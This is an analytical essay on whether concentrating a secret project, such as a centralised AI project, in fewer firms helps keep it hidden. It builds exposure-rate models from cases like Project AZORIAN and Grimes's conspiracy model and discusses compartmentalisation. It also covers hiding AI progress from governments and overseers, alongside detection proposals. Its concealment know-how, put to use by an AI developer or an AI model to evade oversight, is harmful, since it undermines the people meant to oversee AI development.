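# How the number of firms in a large secret project affects whether it stays hidden

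## What it means to keep a large project secret

A government building a new weapon, or a company training a very large AI system, may need much of an industry's capacity, and so the cooperation of its firms. If the project is secret, some of those firms have to keep the secret too. One claim is that such projects are easier to conceal when a few firms hold most of the industry's capacity, because the organisers have to trust fewer firms. This bears on proposals for *centralised development*, which means building a technology in one project, usually state-led or state-backed, instead of in several competing ones. Concealing a centralised AI project might protect it from theft, but it might also hide the project from the people whose job is to oversee it.

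Suppose a government needs 60% of its country's output of a special glass for two years and wants nobody outside the project to learn why. The country might have two firms that each make 30% of the glass, or thirty that each make 2%. The government gets the same amount of glass either way. The same number of people might even learn the purpose, since 150 at each of two firms and ten at each of thirty both come to 300. If the secret is still harder to keep with thirty firms, then the number of firms must matter apart from the number of people who know.

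The 60% is the project's *capacity share*, the fraction of an industry's total output that the project uses. *Concentration* is the degree to which a few firms hold most of the industry's capacity, so it is high with two glassmakers and low with thirty. A very important project can still have a modest capacity share. Epoch AI's best guess in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* is that the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had computing power equal to fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, a small part of the world's total. The claim about concentration applies most strongly to projects that need a much larger share of their industry.

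### Knowing the purpose and filling an order

The thirty glassmakers need not all know the secret. A *witting person* knows enough about the project's purpose to expose it, unlike someone who only works on a part. Intelligence services use "witting" in nearly this sense. A *trusted institution* is a firm, agency or other body that must stay silent to keep the secret, because some of its people are witting. A glassmaker that ships crates to an unnamed buyer under an ordinary contract is a supplier, not a trusted institution, even if the project cannot do without its glass.

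In 1974 the CIA's Project AZORIAN tried to lift a sunken Soviet submarine from the floor of the Pacific, more than three miles down, using a purpose-built ship called the Glomar Explorer. According to Spyscape's *The CIA Heist of a Russian Nuclear Sub*, a popular account, the plan called for two kinds of contract. The CIA would sign a "black" contract with an established private company, whose chief executive and a few trusted directors would know the truth. That company could then sign "white" contracts with shipbuilders and engineers without telling them about the CIA's part. If this account is right, a list of everyone who worked on the ship would greatly overstate the number of institutions trusted with the secret.

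Keeping suppliers uninformed is a form of *compartmentalisation*, which means giving each person or firm only the information its own task needs. The US military does the same with its special access programmes, which protect some information more strictly than other information at the same level of classification. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) requires officials to limit access to the minimum number of people necessary, each of whom must have a "valid need to know". But such rules cannot stop people from drawing conclusions. An engineer who receives an order for a claw that can lift 1,750 tons from the sea floor may guess a good deal that the contract leaves out, so a firm can become witting without anyone having decided to trust it.

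### What the organisers hide, and from whom

People can mean different things when they call a project secret. The organisers may be hiding its existence, purpose, methods or progress from the public, a rival state, the legislature, a regulator or competing firms.

*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010), a law review article on government secrets, uses a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988. A secret is *shallow* if outsiders know that someone is withholding something from them but not what it is, and *deep* if they do not know there is anything to find out. Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree and measures it by how many people know the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. He also points out that depth depends on how generally one describes the secret. Hardly any weapons project is a deep secret if one describes it only as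 a way to defeat an enemy, because everyone knows that governments look for those.

The US Department of Defense has formal categories for something like this distinction. *DoDI 5205.11* (2024), its instruction on special access programmes, calls a programme "acknowledged" if its existence is open but its technologies, materials and techniques are classified, and "unacknowledged" if its existence is secret too. "Waived" programmes are unacknowledged programmes with tighter access, even within Congress. On the defence and intelligence committees, only the chair, the senior member of the other party, the staff directors and one security manager may have access, unless the Secretary of Defense or the deputy approves more people. The Federation of American Scientists, describing older rules, put the number of members of Congress whom officials could tell at eight. Most of the legislators who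 vote on funding for such a programme may therefore know no more about it than the public does.

The secret in AZORIAN was the purpose of the ship, the Glomar Explorer, which was itself in plain view. The billionaire Howard Hughes had said publicly that it was there to mine manganese from the seabed. According to the CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN*, Soviet ships watched it for much of the month or more that its crew spent on the salvage, but didn't learn what the crew was doing.

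A project's progress can be the most valuable thing to hide. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) counts the fact that atomic weapons were feasible among the most important secrets of the Second World War. Governments did not know whether a bomb would take years or decades, or how much it would cost, and many were reluctant to spend heavily on something that might fail. The bombing of Hiroshima showed everyone that a bomb was feasible, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme at once. Days later the US government published the Smyth Report, which described much of how the Americans had made the bomb. The project's existence and purpose were public by then, but some of its methods were still secret, including implosion, which the report left out and which involves squeezing plutonium until it explodes.

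Writers on AI worry about several of these secrets. The existence of the leading AI companies is public, but *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, predicted that the Chinese state would obtain their methods unless the companies became much more careful. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post, considers a well-known company concealing that its AI systems have begun to speed up its own research dramatically. The company might fear that a rival state would steal the system, that competitors would race harder, or that its own government would slow it down or nationalise it, perhaps under pressure from a frightened public. The post rates such secrecy as somewhat unlikely but plausible.

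It matters which of these outsiders the organisers want to hide the project from, because each finds out in different ways. A legislature can call witnesses, a rival state has spies and satellites, and a competitor can hire people away. Organisers who succeed against one may not try against another. The Soviet bomb programme, which had less to lose from spies than the American one, ran its laboratory in Moscow. Ord relates that when a physicist got lost on his first visit, a local child told him the laboratory was over the fence, where they were making the atomic bomb.

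### Leaks, exposure and traces

A *leak* occurs when protected information reaches someone not authorised to have it, whether through carelessness, disclosure to the press or espionage. *Exposure* occurs when the people the organisers were hiding the secret from learn of it. Most leaks do not cause exposure, though the two are easy to confuse.

AZORIAN had leaks of both sorts. Before the salvage began, an anonymous source told the Soviet Embassy in Washington that the United States was planning to raise a submarine, according to Invention & Technology's *Top Secret*. The CIA wanted above all to keep the project from the Soviet government, yet the salvage went ahead while the Soviet navy watched. The leak that exposed the project began in June 1974, when thieves broke into the offices of the Summa Corporation and took secret documents, one of which linked Hughes, the CIA and the ship. The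 CIA asked the FBI for help in finding that document, the FBI brought in the Los Angeles police, and the search drew attention. By the autumn reporters were hearing rumours. They held back for a time at the request of the CIA's director, until the *Los Angeles Times* published an account in February 1975 and a national broadcast gave the full story in March.

By late June the Soviets knew and had a ship guarding the site, and the White House called off a second attempt to recover the rest of the submarine. So the American public learned the secret some months before the CIA could tell that the Soviets had understood it. The government neither confirmed nor denied any of it. The CIA historian Robarge writes in *The Glomar Explorer in Film and Print* that for years afterwards the agency's role was one of its "most open secrets".

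Nobody at Summa had to talk for this to happen. A trusted institution can expose a secret through poor physical security as well as through its people, which is one reason to think the number of institutions might matter separately from the number of people who know.

A *trace* is observable evidence of a project that exists even if nobody talks or steals information, such as power use, construction or missing supply. Secrecy can itself create traces. Ord reports that in 1940 the Soviets realised the Americans must be working on a bomb because the names of prominent physicists and chemists had started disappearing from scientific journals.

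### The argument in four premises

These terms let us state the claim about concentration as an argument and check it one step at a time. The argument's fourth premise is also its conclusion.

Premise 1: A project with a large capacity share needs the cooperation of whoever holds that capacity.

Premise 2: Each trusted institution adds a risk of exposure of its own, beyond the risk that comes from the number of witting people.

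Premise 3: Firms differ in how well they keep secrets.

A project of a given size is easier to hide when the work is concentrated in fewer institutions, because fewer have to be trusted with the secret and a careless one is less likely to be among them.

Premise 1 is nearly arithmetic, since nobody can buy 60% of the glass from firms that make 40% of it. But the argument needs the stronger claim that the firms supplying the capacity must also know what it is for. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an essay against the idea that governments will take over the whole AI supply chain, gives a reason to doubt this. According to the essay, most military technologies rely on an open industrial base and keep the secret knowledge for the last few steps of production. Where that is possible, a project could use most of an industry and trust almost none of it with the secret. Concentration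 might even make this harder. A glassmaker with 30% of national output receives half of the government's order and may well ask what it is for, while one with 2% receives a thirtieth and has much less evidence of its purpose. The best historical evidence on this premise comes from the contractors and suppliers of the Manhattan Project, which stretched the limits of American capacity, according to a book review titled *The Manhattan Project* (2022). For AI, the corresponding evidence is about who makes the chips and runs the data centres, and how much they would have to know.

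Premise 2 is the premise most likely to be accepted without examination, because it resembles a more obvious claim about people. Pozen argues that when more people know a secret, more of them might reveal it, deliberately or accidentally, and outsiders have more communication among insiders to learn from. These risks would exist even if 300 people all worked in a single firm. To show that the secret is less safe when the same 300 people are spread across thirty firms instead of two, one must identify risks that come with each firm, such as another office to burgle or another set of managers who may fall out with the organisers. A simple probability model can separate the effect of adding people from the effect of adding firms. Company buyouts and price-fixing cartels offer a rough test with real cases, since both may require a group of firms to keep the same secret and the size of the group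 varies.

Pozen illustrates Premise 3 with a hypothetical CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister, known only to the agency's leaders and a few White House officials. The CIA people have similar backgrounds and work in a culture of secrecy. If a handful of Justice Department lawyers, whose main duty is to enforce the law, are also told, they may well object. If they cannot stop the plot, they may take their case to other officials, and more people will then know about it. Adding a few people from one new institution can therefore put the secret at greater risk than adding many more CIA officers might.

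If that is right, which institutions a government chooses could matter more than how many, but this does not clearly favour using fewer firms. A government that needs thirty glassmakers will probably end up with a careless one, but if it needs the only two large glassmakers in the country and one is careless, it cannot replace that firm. The relevant evidence covers how firms handle confidential work, and intelligence programmes that relied on few or many companies.

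Premise 4 only compares the two versions of the glass project, so it could be true even if both came to light within a year. It also assumes that traces of the project don't expose it first, and for AI they might. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes chips and data centres as the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and adds that the research needs relatively few chips, which makes it harder to detect than the covert weapons programmes of the past. A project that used a large share of capacity would be harder to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that, of about 20 million AI chips produced, outsiders could not trace around a million to an owner. A project that needed 60% of the chips produced would have to run mostly on chips whose owners outsiders could name, however few firms knew about it.

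## How each added firm changes the chance of exposure

According to Premise 2, each trusted institution adds a risk of exposure beyond the risk from the people in it. The best-known mathematical model of secret-keeping, from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), does not include institutions. Grimes used it to test whether alleged conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed hidden for as long as they would have had to. Its inputs are the number of people who know, the time that has passed, and the chance that any one person exposes the secret in a given year.

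### A model that counts only people

If N people know the secret and each independently has a probability p of exposing it in a given year, the chance that all of them keep it for one year is (1 − p)^N. When pN is small, the project's *exposure rate* (the expected number of exposures per year) is about pN, and the chance that the secret survives t years is about e^(−pNt), where e is about 2.718. Doubling the number of people therefore reduces the chance of keeping the secret as much as doubling the time.

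Grimes writes the rate as 1 − (1 − p)^N, which never exceeds one event a year however many people know. This cap makes almost no difference for a few thousand people. But for the 411,000 NASA employees he assigns to a faked moon landing, his formula gives a 95% chance of exposure after 3.68 years, compared with about 1.8 years under the simpler one.

He uses a p of 4.09 in a million. At that value, 300 people in the glass industry who knew the secret would have a 99.8% chance of keeping it for two years. Up to 1,257 people could know a secret that has to last ten years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure.

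If the total number of witting people is fixed, the number of firms doesn't change the chance that they all stay silent. Let p be the chance that a witting person talks within a year. Two glassmakers with 150 witting people each both stay silent for a year with probability (1 − p)^150 × (1 − p)^150 = (1 − p)^300. For thirty glassmakers with ten each, the probability is ((1 − p)^10)^30, which is also (1 − p)^300. So if a secret could be exposed only by witting people talking, Premise 2 would be false, and a government could spread its order over any number of firms without raising the risk, provided that the total number of witting people stayed the same.

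In real projects N changes, and the original paper handled this incorrectly. Grimes multiplied the current exposure rate by all the time that had passed, as if the number of people had never changed. In one of his examples, 5,000 people know the secret at first, the number halves every ten years, and p is 5 in a million. The calculated chance that the secret had come out rose to 12% after 14 years and then fell, which is impossible because the chance that something has already happened cannot go down. A reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed this out three days after publication in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) describes finding the same mistake by simulating the model.

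*Correction* (Grimes, 2016), which the journal published that March, replaced the multiplication with an integral that adds up the rate over the whole time the secret is kept. With this change, the chance of exposure in the example reaches about 20% after 14 years and levels off near 30%. The results for a constant N did not change. In the corrected model, the chance of exposure depends on person-years of knowledge, so it is the same for 1,000 people who know the secret for two years as for 200 who know it for ten. Engineers who leave the project still count because they still know the secret.

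### Where the estimate of p comes from

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders exposed. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Peter Buxtun revealed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left black men with syphilis untreated. Frederic Whitehurst revealed that the FBI's forensic laboratory used unsound methods. In each case, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out, and calculated the lowest p that fits this assumption. The last column below gives the exposure rate this implies for the whole institution.

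| Case | People counted | Years hidden | p, per person per year | Rate for the whole institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million | 11.6% a year |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million | 2.8% a year |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million | 11.6% a year |

The numbers of people are very rough. The 30,000 for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff, though Grimes accepts that far fewer probably knew about the programme. Robbins suggests hundreds or even tens. If 300 people knew, p would be about a hundred times higher. Grimes chose large numbers to show that secrets would come out even under assumptions that favour the conspirators. That is a reasonable way to argue against a moon-landing hoax, but it makes 4 in a million a poor estimate for somebody planning a real project.

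The durations can be disputed too. Grimes counts the Tuskegee study from 1947, when he thinks it became unethical because penicillin could have cured the men. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that the deception began in 1932 and that the count should cover the whole time people kept the secret, regardless of its ethics. Counting all 40 years would lower the Tuskegee value to about 2.6 in a million.

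A more serious objection is that all three secrets came out. The data leave out secrets that nobody has exposed, whose keepers may have been more careful. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares this to believing that all toupees look bad because one has only noticed the bad ones. Grimes concedes that the selection may bias p upwards, but thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for it. Generous headcounts do lower p, but nobody knows which error is larger, because that depends on the missing secrets.

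A larger sample of scandals would not help either. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, notes that researchers can only study secrets that have come out and cannot check whether these resemble the rest. He rejects an experiment as infeasible because it would need participants who were prone to dishonesty and faced life-altering consequences for talking. In the discussion that nmrqip started, the journal's handling editor defended the three estimates as better than none. Richard Tol, a critic, replied that three observations were too few to support any conclusion. Grimes has not added to them since. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, applies the corrected model to a growing number of people but takes p from the earlier paper.

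The parameter p has to be the rate of events that actually expose the secret, which is lower than the rate of leaks. Grimes assumes that any leak from a conspirator is enough to expose the secret, but Hagen shows that this fails even for PRISM. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also came forward before Snowden. Little happened until Snowden produced documents. The value of p also depends on whom the organisers are hiding the secret from. In all three of Grimes's cases, they were hiding it from the public, or from patients and defendants among the public. A spy who reports to a rival state only has to convince that state's intelligence service, so p could be higher for a project whose organisers mainly want to avoid foreign discovery.

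Finally, p can change. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* predicts that the risk of leaks and whistleblowing at an AI company will rise with the importance of the development as well as the number of people who know. Governments that want to detect secret projects could try to raise p. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes secure and anonymous channels for reporting secret AI projects, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds financial rewards. Organisers can try to lower p by imposing harsher penalties or choosing more carefully whom to tell. Ross thinks undiscovered conspiracies may differ from the NSA in these two ways.

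### What a firm adds besides its people

Thirty firms might be riskier than two, even if the same number of people do the secret work, for at least three reasons.

One effect of adding firms is more overhead. Every firm trusted with the secret needs some people who know it but do none of the work, such as an executive to approve the contract, a lawyer to read it and security staff to protect it. Thirty firms need thirty such groups. This is consistent with Grimes's model, but it means that N, the number of people who know the secret, will probably grow with the number of firms.

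Firms can also expose a project in ways that depend little on how many of their people know about it. A firm has one document store and one computer network, and a single weakness in either can expose everything in it. The burglary at the Summa Corporation was one example. Grimes leaves out such events because he considers only exposure by the conspirators themselves, deliberate or accidental. A firm may also refuse to take part after the organisers have explained what they want, leaving its managers with knowledge of the secret but no stake in the project. Or it may agree to take part and later sue the organisers over money.

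Links between firms also add risk. Firms that work together exchange drawings, ship parts and hold meetings, and an outsider can intercept a message or notice a delivery. If every firm deals with every other, three firms have three links and thirty firms have 435. Thirty firms have only thirty links if each deals only with the organisers.

Putting these together gives an exposure rate for the whole project:

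**total rate = p × (sum of Nᵢ) + (sum of hᵢ) + c × (number of links)**

Here Nᵢ is the number of witting people at firm i, including its overhead, and p is still the yearly rate at which one such person exposes the secret. The yearly rate at which firm i exposes it through a failure of the firm itself is hᵢ, and c is the yearly rate for one link. The chance that the secret survives t years is exp(−total rate × t). For now every firm has the same p and h, though real firms differ in both. If h and c are zero, the formula reduces to Grimes's model. Premise 2 amounts to the claim that they are not zero, or that overhead makes N rise with the number of firms.

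### A worked example

Suppose 2,000 people know a project's secret, it has to be kept for five years, and p is Grimes's 4.09 in a million. The expected number of leaks from these people is then 4.09 in a million × 2,000 × 5, or about 0.041, and the chance that the secret survives is exp(−0.041), or about 96%.

Suppose each firm has an h of 2% a year, a figure invented to show how the formula behaves. Three firms add 3 × 0.02 × 5 = 0.3, and survival falls to 71%. Thirty firms add 3.0, and survival falls to 5%. The table compares this with some other additions to the same 2,000 people, using invented values of h and c throughout.

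| Added to the 2,000 people | Survival with 3 firms | Survival with 30 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96% | 96% |
| 50 extra witting people per firm | 96% | 93% |
| h of 0.1% a year | 95% | 83% |
| h of 2% a year | 71% | 5% |
| A link between every pair of firms, c of 0.1% a year | 95% | 11% |

Overhead has little effect here. Thirty firms with 50 extra people each add 1,500 witting people, which lowers survival by only about three percentage points. At this value of p, a single firm with an h of 2% adds as much risk as almost 4,900 witting people. So if p is about 4 in a million, whether the number of firms matters depends almost entirely on h and c.

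With the value of p from the FBI case, the fifty people each firm brings in add about 1.2% a year to the risk of exposure. That is close to the invented h, so overhead alone would be a good reason to use fewer firms. But 2,000 witting people would by themselves cut the chance of staying hidden for five years to about 9%, so organisers should worry about headcount first.

Nobody seems to have measured h or c well. Grimes's cases can't be used to separate h from p, and he attributes the whole risk in each case to individuals. The implied rate is 11.6% a year for both the NSA and the FBI laboratory, although he counts sixty times as many people at the NSA. One could fit all three cases equally well by setting p to zero and giving each institution its own rate, between 3% and 12% a year, regardless of its size. The data behind the headcount model therefore don't support counting people rather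 than institutions. They also aren't evidence that h is really that high, since the sample contains only secrets that came out. Separating h from p would require cases in which the number of institutions varies while the number of people stays about the same.

The number of firms can matter even when h is small. If h is 0.1% a year, going from three firms to thirty lowers the chance that the project stays hidden for five years by about twelve percentage points. If h is 0.01% a year, the same increase lowers that chance by about one point, and a government could reasonably ignore the number of firms when placing its orders.

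### When failures coincide

Adding up the hᵢ assumes that firms fail independently, but their failures often have a shared cause. Thirty glassmakers might store their drawings with the same software company, so that one break-in exposes them all, or a newspaper might start investigating the whole industry. Since one exposure is enough to end the secret, thirty firms failing together do no more harm than one failing alone. Shared causes therefore make each extra firm less dangerous than the formula implies.

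Suppose that three quarters of each firm's 2% comes from a system that all the firms share, and only the remaining 0.5% is its own. The shared system then adds 1.5% a year once, however many firms there are. Survival over five years becomes 83% with three firms and 42% with thirty, where independent failures gave 71% and 5%. Thirty firms are still worse, but by a much smaller margin. (Sharing a system might also make it a more attractive target, which would raise the 1.5%.)

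If secrecy depends entirely on the least careful firm, the number of firms may not matter. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, an economic analysis of computer security, Varian considers systems that are only as reliable as their least careful member. He compares them to a city wall, where the defence depends on the lowest point. No member has a reason to build higher than that point, because the extra height protects nobody. Varian finds that if all the members are identical, reliability is the same however many there are. It falls as members are added only if some find effort harder than others do, since a larger group is more likely to include one who finds it very hard.

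Whether a secret project resembles Varian's wall depends on the threat. If the firms are equally well defended, a foreign intelligence service that tries the same method on every firm will get into all of them or none. Burglaries, refusals and contract disputes are more like separate accidents, and thirty firms will have more of them than three. A real project presumably faces both kinds of threat.

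Uncertainty about h has much the same effect as a shared system. Suppose an organiser thinks h is equally likely to be zero or 4%, and the same for every firm. The average is still 2%, but the organiser should put the probability that thirty firms keep the secret for five years at about 48%, because there is an even chance that firms add no risk. For three firms, the probability is 74%. The 5% in the table is therefore too pessimistic a forecast, even for somebody who thinks h averages 2%.

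Ross argues that individuals don't leak independently of one another either. Senior conspirators can threaten junior ones, so one person's silence makes another's more likely. He also argues that someone who has kept a secret for ten years is more likely to keep it for another year than a newcomer is to keep it for a first. If he is right about the second point, each person's yearly chance of leaking, p, falls over time, and a firm that joins late adds people when they are most likely to leak. A project that recruits its firms one after another would then be more likely to be exposed than one that starts with all of them, for the same number of person-years.

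### Telling fewer people and fewer firms

Organisers can reduce most of these terms through compartmentalisation. If fewer people at a firm know the purpose, Nᵢ is smaller. If the firm holds only the documents for its own task, a burglar may find nothing that reveals the project, so hᵢ is smaller too. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, the liaison between the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s, who described how planners divided up their plans partly to limit the damage from any one leak.

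For this reason, some writers on AI expect that few people would know about a secret project. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that the first AI system to match the best humans at every cognitive task would by default stay secret for some months. Only the company's leadership, its security staff and a few teams in an internal silo would know what the system could do. Even if that were several hundred people, the headcount term would be tiny at Grimes's p, and small over a few months even at the FBI value.

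But compartmentalisation has drawbacks. Engineers who cannot see each other's work may repeat it or miss each other's mistakes, and every request for access takes time. Precise boundaries are also hard to draw. The AI company Conjecture, in its internal policy on information that could do harm if it spread, argues that many small secrets are harder to keep track of than a few large ones. It therefore prefers to close off whole projects rather than individual insights, and accepts that this hides more than necessary.

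Any delay increases t, which multiplies every term in the formula. Suppose the thirty firms with an h of 2% adopt stricter rules that halve the number of witting people but make the project take a quarter longer, which adds fifteen months. If h stays the same, survival drops from 5% to about 2%, because the extra time adds more risk from the firms than the rules remove from witting people, whose risk was already small.

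Keeping most of the firms from knowing the purpose would work much better. If 27 of the 30 firms can fill their orders without learning it, they are suppliers and add no h. With all 2,000 people who know the purpose at the other three firms, the secret has a 62% chance of surviving, even if the project takes seven years instead of five. This depends on the 27 suppliers not working out what they are making. A supplier that works it out may have a higher h than the three trusted firms, because nobody has vetted its staff or asked it to keep anything secret.

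## How firms differ in secrecy and why the choice of firms matters

In the 1970s Christopher Boyce, a clerk at the California company TRW, photographed thousands of documents about a CIA satellite project and passed them to Soviet agents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SPY* (1985), he later told a Senate panel that staff drank rum in the vault that housed the project and mixed banana daiquiris in a machine meant for destroying codes. His supervisor once used a security badge with a monkey's face on it to come and go. Boyce had reasons to blame his employer, and witnesses from TRW said the company had tightened its security. But if he was even roughly right, TRW was a much riskier place to keep a secret than a firm that checked badges properly.

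Every firm in the previous section's worked example had the same risk, but under Premise 3 real firms differ. In this section, a firm's exposure rate is its total yearly risk, from both its people and its own failures.

### What secrecy culture consists of

A firm's *secrecy culture* is its habits, rules, loyalties and incentives about keeping information secret. Some of it depends on people outside the firm. Boyce said that government investigators interviewed his parents and their acquaintances but none of his own friends, who knew what he thought of the CIA. *Pentagon's Porous Security Shield* (1985), a press report from the same month, describes an engineer at Hughes Aircraft whose clearance was 28 years old and had never been updated when he began selling secrets. The Pentagon then had 280,000 unprocessed clearance applications, so a contractor could follow every vetting rule and still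 employ people whom nobody had properly checked.

Secrecy within a firm depends heavily on whether staff keep information from colleagues who don't need it. Rules can encourage this but may have side effects. Hannah (2005), in *Should I Keep a Secret?*, surveyed 111 employees of two high-tech firms. Employees who knew more about the restrictions on who could see trade secrets felt less obliged to protect them, while those who knew more about the procedures for handling secrets felt more obliged. Both relationships depended on how strictly employees thought the firm enforced the rules. Perhaps people resent being shut out, but the survey measured feelings of obligation rather than leaks, and it can't show whether those feelings came before or after employees learned the rules. If the restrictions do weaken employees' sense of duty, compartmentalisation has another drawback, since it consists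 largely of such restrictions.

Staff turnover matters because people take what they know with them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Keeping Trade Secrets Secret* reports that current and former employees threaten a company's secrets more than spying competitors do. Suppose a glassmaker has 150 jobs that require knowing the purpose of the government's order, and a fifth of the people in those jobs leave and are replaced each year. After five years, 300 people have learned the secret, and the total time they have known it is 50% greater than if nobody had left. Turnover depends partly on the law. In some American states, courts may treat a move to a new employer as unlawful if the employee would inevitably disclose the old employer's secrets there. Other states reject this idea, and *Managing the Risk of Trade Secret Loss* (2012), a law article, says the split has led to notable differences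 in how often people change jobs.

Palmquist, in *Listen Do You Want to Know a Secret*, warns that if leaders preach secrecy but let inside information slip in press interviews, their employees will probably become just as careless. Palmquist is summarising Robertson, Hannah and Lautsch (2015), who argue in *The secret to protecting trade secrets* that firms need a "positive secrecy climate", in which employees value keeping secrets and see it as part of their job. They reason that employees cause most leaks even though non-disclosure agreements are common.

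However, loyalty to a firm may not carry over to a government project. An engineer who would never tell a competitor how the company makes its glass might feel differently about keeping a weapon secret. A firm's lawyers might worry that taking part is illegal, or that the firm owes its shareholders an explanation. So a firm that is among the most discreet in its industry about its own products could be among the least discreet about the project. Penalties for talking partly offset this, but they only deter people who expect to be caught. When he testified, Boyce was serving 68 years for espionage and for the banks he robbed after escaping from prison.

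### Choosing the most discreet firms first

Suppose ten glassmakers each hold 10% of national capacity, and their exposure rates are 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 8, 8, 16 and 16% a year. These rates are invented, like those in the previous section. The government knows the rates and recruits as many firms as it needs, starting with the most discreet. The table compares the project's chance of staying hidden for five years with the average chance if the government picked the same number of firms at random.

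| Capacity share | Firms needed | Combined rate of the most discreet | Survival, most discreet first | Survival, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 2% a year | 90% | 57% |
| 40% | 4 | 6% a year | 74% | 32% |
| 60% | 6 | 14% a year | 50% | 17% |
| 80% | 8 | 30% a year | 22% | 9% |
| 100% | 10 | 62% a year | 5% | 5% |

A project with a capacity share of 20% can use the two best firms and will probably stay hidden. At 60% it has an even chance of staying hidden, and at 100% it has almost none. Some of this decline comes from the number of firms alone. If all ten firms had a rate of 1%, survival would still fall from 90% with two firms to 74% with six and 61% with ten. The rest comes from having to use firms the government would rather avoid. The last two glassmakers add 32 percentage points a year, more than the other eight combined.

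Because of this selection effect, a project's capacity share matters even if the number of firms in the industry never changes. The effect also makes it useful to know which firms are discreet. Good information about the firms raises the chance of success from 17% to 50% at a share of 60%, but it doesn't help in choosing firms at a share of 100%, because the project needs all of them.

Real organisers would fall somewhere between the last two columns, since they can only guess at the rates and have to do so before they share the secret. If a government discovers that a firm is careless after telling it the secret, it can cancel the order, but the firm's managers and engineers will still know what the order was for. A firm may also refuse to take part, as the telephone company Qwest did when the NSA wanted its customers' call records.

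### When one firm holds most of the capacity

Suppose that a single glassmaker holds 60% of the capacity, so the government has to use it, and that its exposure rate is 16%. The project then has about a 45% chance of staying hidden for five years, slightly worse than the 50% it would have had with six careful firms. Concentration has reduced the number of firms from six to one, but it has also prevented the government from choosing careful firms.

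This example uses the worst rate on the list. The six careful firms have a combined rate of 14%, and eight of the ten glassmakers have lower rates than that, so one large firm with any of those eight rates would be the better option. If the large firm is equally likely to have any of the ten rates, its chance of keeping the secret for five years averages 76%. Using one large firm is therefore risky but probably better than using the six careful ones, provided that a firm with six times the capacity is no leakier than a small one.

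A company with 60% of the country's glass capacity might well be leakier, because it probably has several factories, each with its own document store, and more people who need to know. If the six careful firms merged and kept all their old sites and staff, the combined rate might stay close to 14%. The American government makes some allowance for this in its rules for contractors. It decides separately whether a company's home office and each branch office may have access to classified information, and it treats a parent company and its subsidiary as separate cases. A merger reduces the risk only to the extent that it closes document stores, combines management teams or lets fewer people in on the secret.

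### Whether differences between firms add risk

The arithmetic mostly indicates that an industry whose firms differ is less dangerous than one whose firms are all alike, although the table could easily suggest the opposite.

If a firm's exposure rate is equally likely to be 0 or 20% a year, its secret has a 68% chance of surviving five years. This is the average of 100%, the chance if the rate is 0, and 37%, the chance if it is 20%. A firm with a rate of exactly 10% has the same expected rate but only a 61% chance. The firm with the uncertain rate does better because a secret can be exposed only once, as in the earlier example with an uncertain h.

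The advantage grows with two firms whose rates are independent. Two firms with uncertain rates keep the secret 47% of the time, compared with 37% for two firms whose rates are known to be 10%.

Suppose the government knows that one firm has a rate of 0 and another has a rate of 20%. If it needs only one firm, it picks the first and the secret survives. If it needs both, the chance of keeping the secret is 37%, the same as with two firms at 10%. Differences between firms therefore help only organisers who can choose among them. The ten glassmakers have an average rate of 6.2%, and if the government had to use all of them, it would have a 5% chance of keeping the secret, the same as with ten identical firms at 6.2%.

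Premise 3 therefore needs care. A project that uses more firms is more likely to include a careless one, but it is also more likely to include a very careful one. If the organisers choose firms without knowing how careful each one is, the expected exposure rate per firm stays the same. Differences in secrecy favour projects that need only a small share of capacity, because they can pick the most discreet firms. These differences favour concentration only if the few large firms are discreet or can be made so.

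### Why a firm may spend too little on secrecy

So far each firm's exposure rate has been fixed, but a firm can lower it by spending money on guards, vetting and separate computer networks. The firm pays the full cost of these measures, while the other firms and the government bear most of the loss if the secret gets out. One might therefore expect each firm to spend too little and rely on the others. Economists call this free riding.

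The size of the shortfall depends on how the firms' efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared the usual case, in which contributions to a shared good add up, with a "weakest-link" rule, under which everybody gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides. He found that the shortfall tends to be considerably smaller under the weakest-link rule. Where efforts add up, a firm can do less because others will make up the difference. In Varian's model of that case, the firm with the most to gain per unit of cost does all the work, and the rest do nothing. Under the weakest-link rule, no firm can make up for another's lack of effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested Hirshleifer's prediction in experiments with people, and the results strongly confirmed it.

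If secrecy depends on the least careful firm, free riding in the ordinary sense is a smaller problem than it first appears, but Varian's model still allows for two other problems. In the model, each firm values keeping the secret at v, and each unit of effort costs it c. The chance of keeping the secret, P(x), depends on the least careful firm's effort, x. A firm adds effort until the last unit is worth only what it costs, which happens when v × P′(x) = c. If P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), the chance of exposure at that point is c/v.

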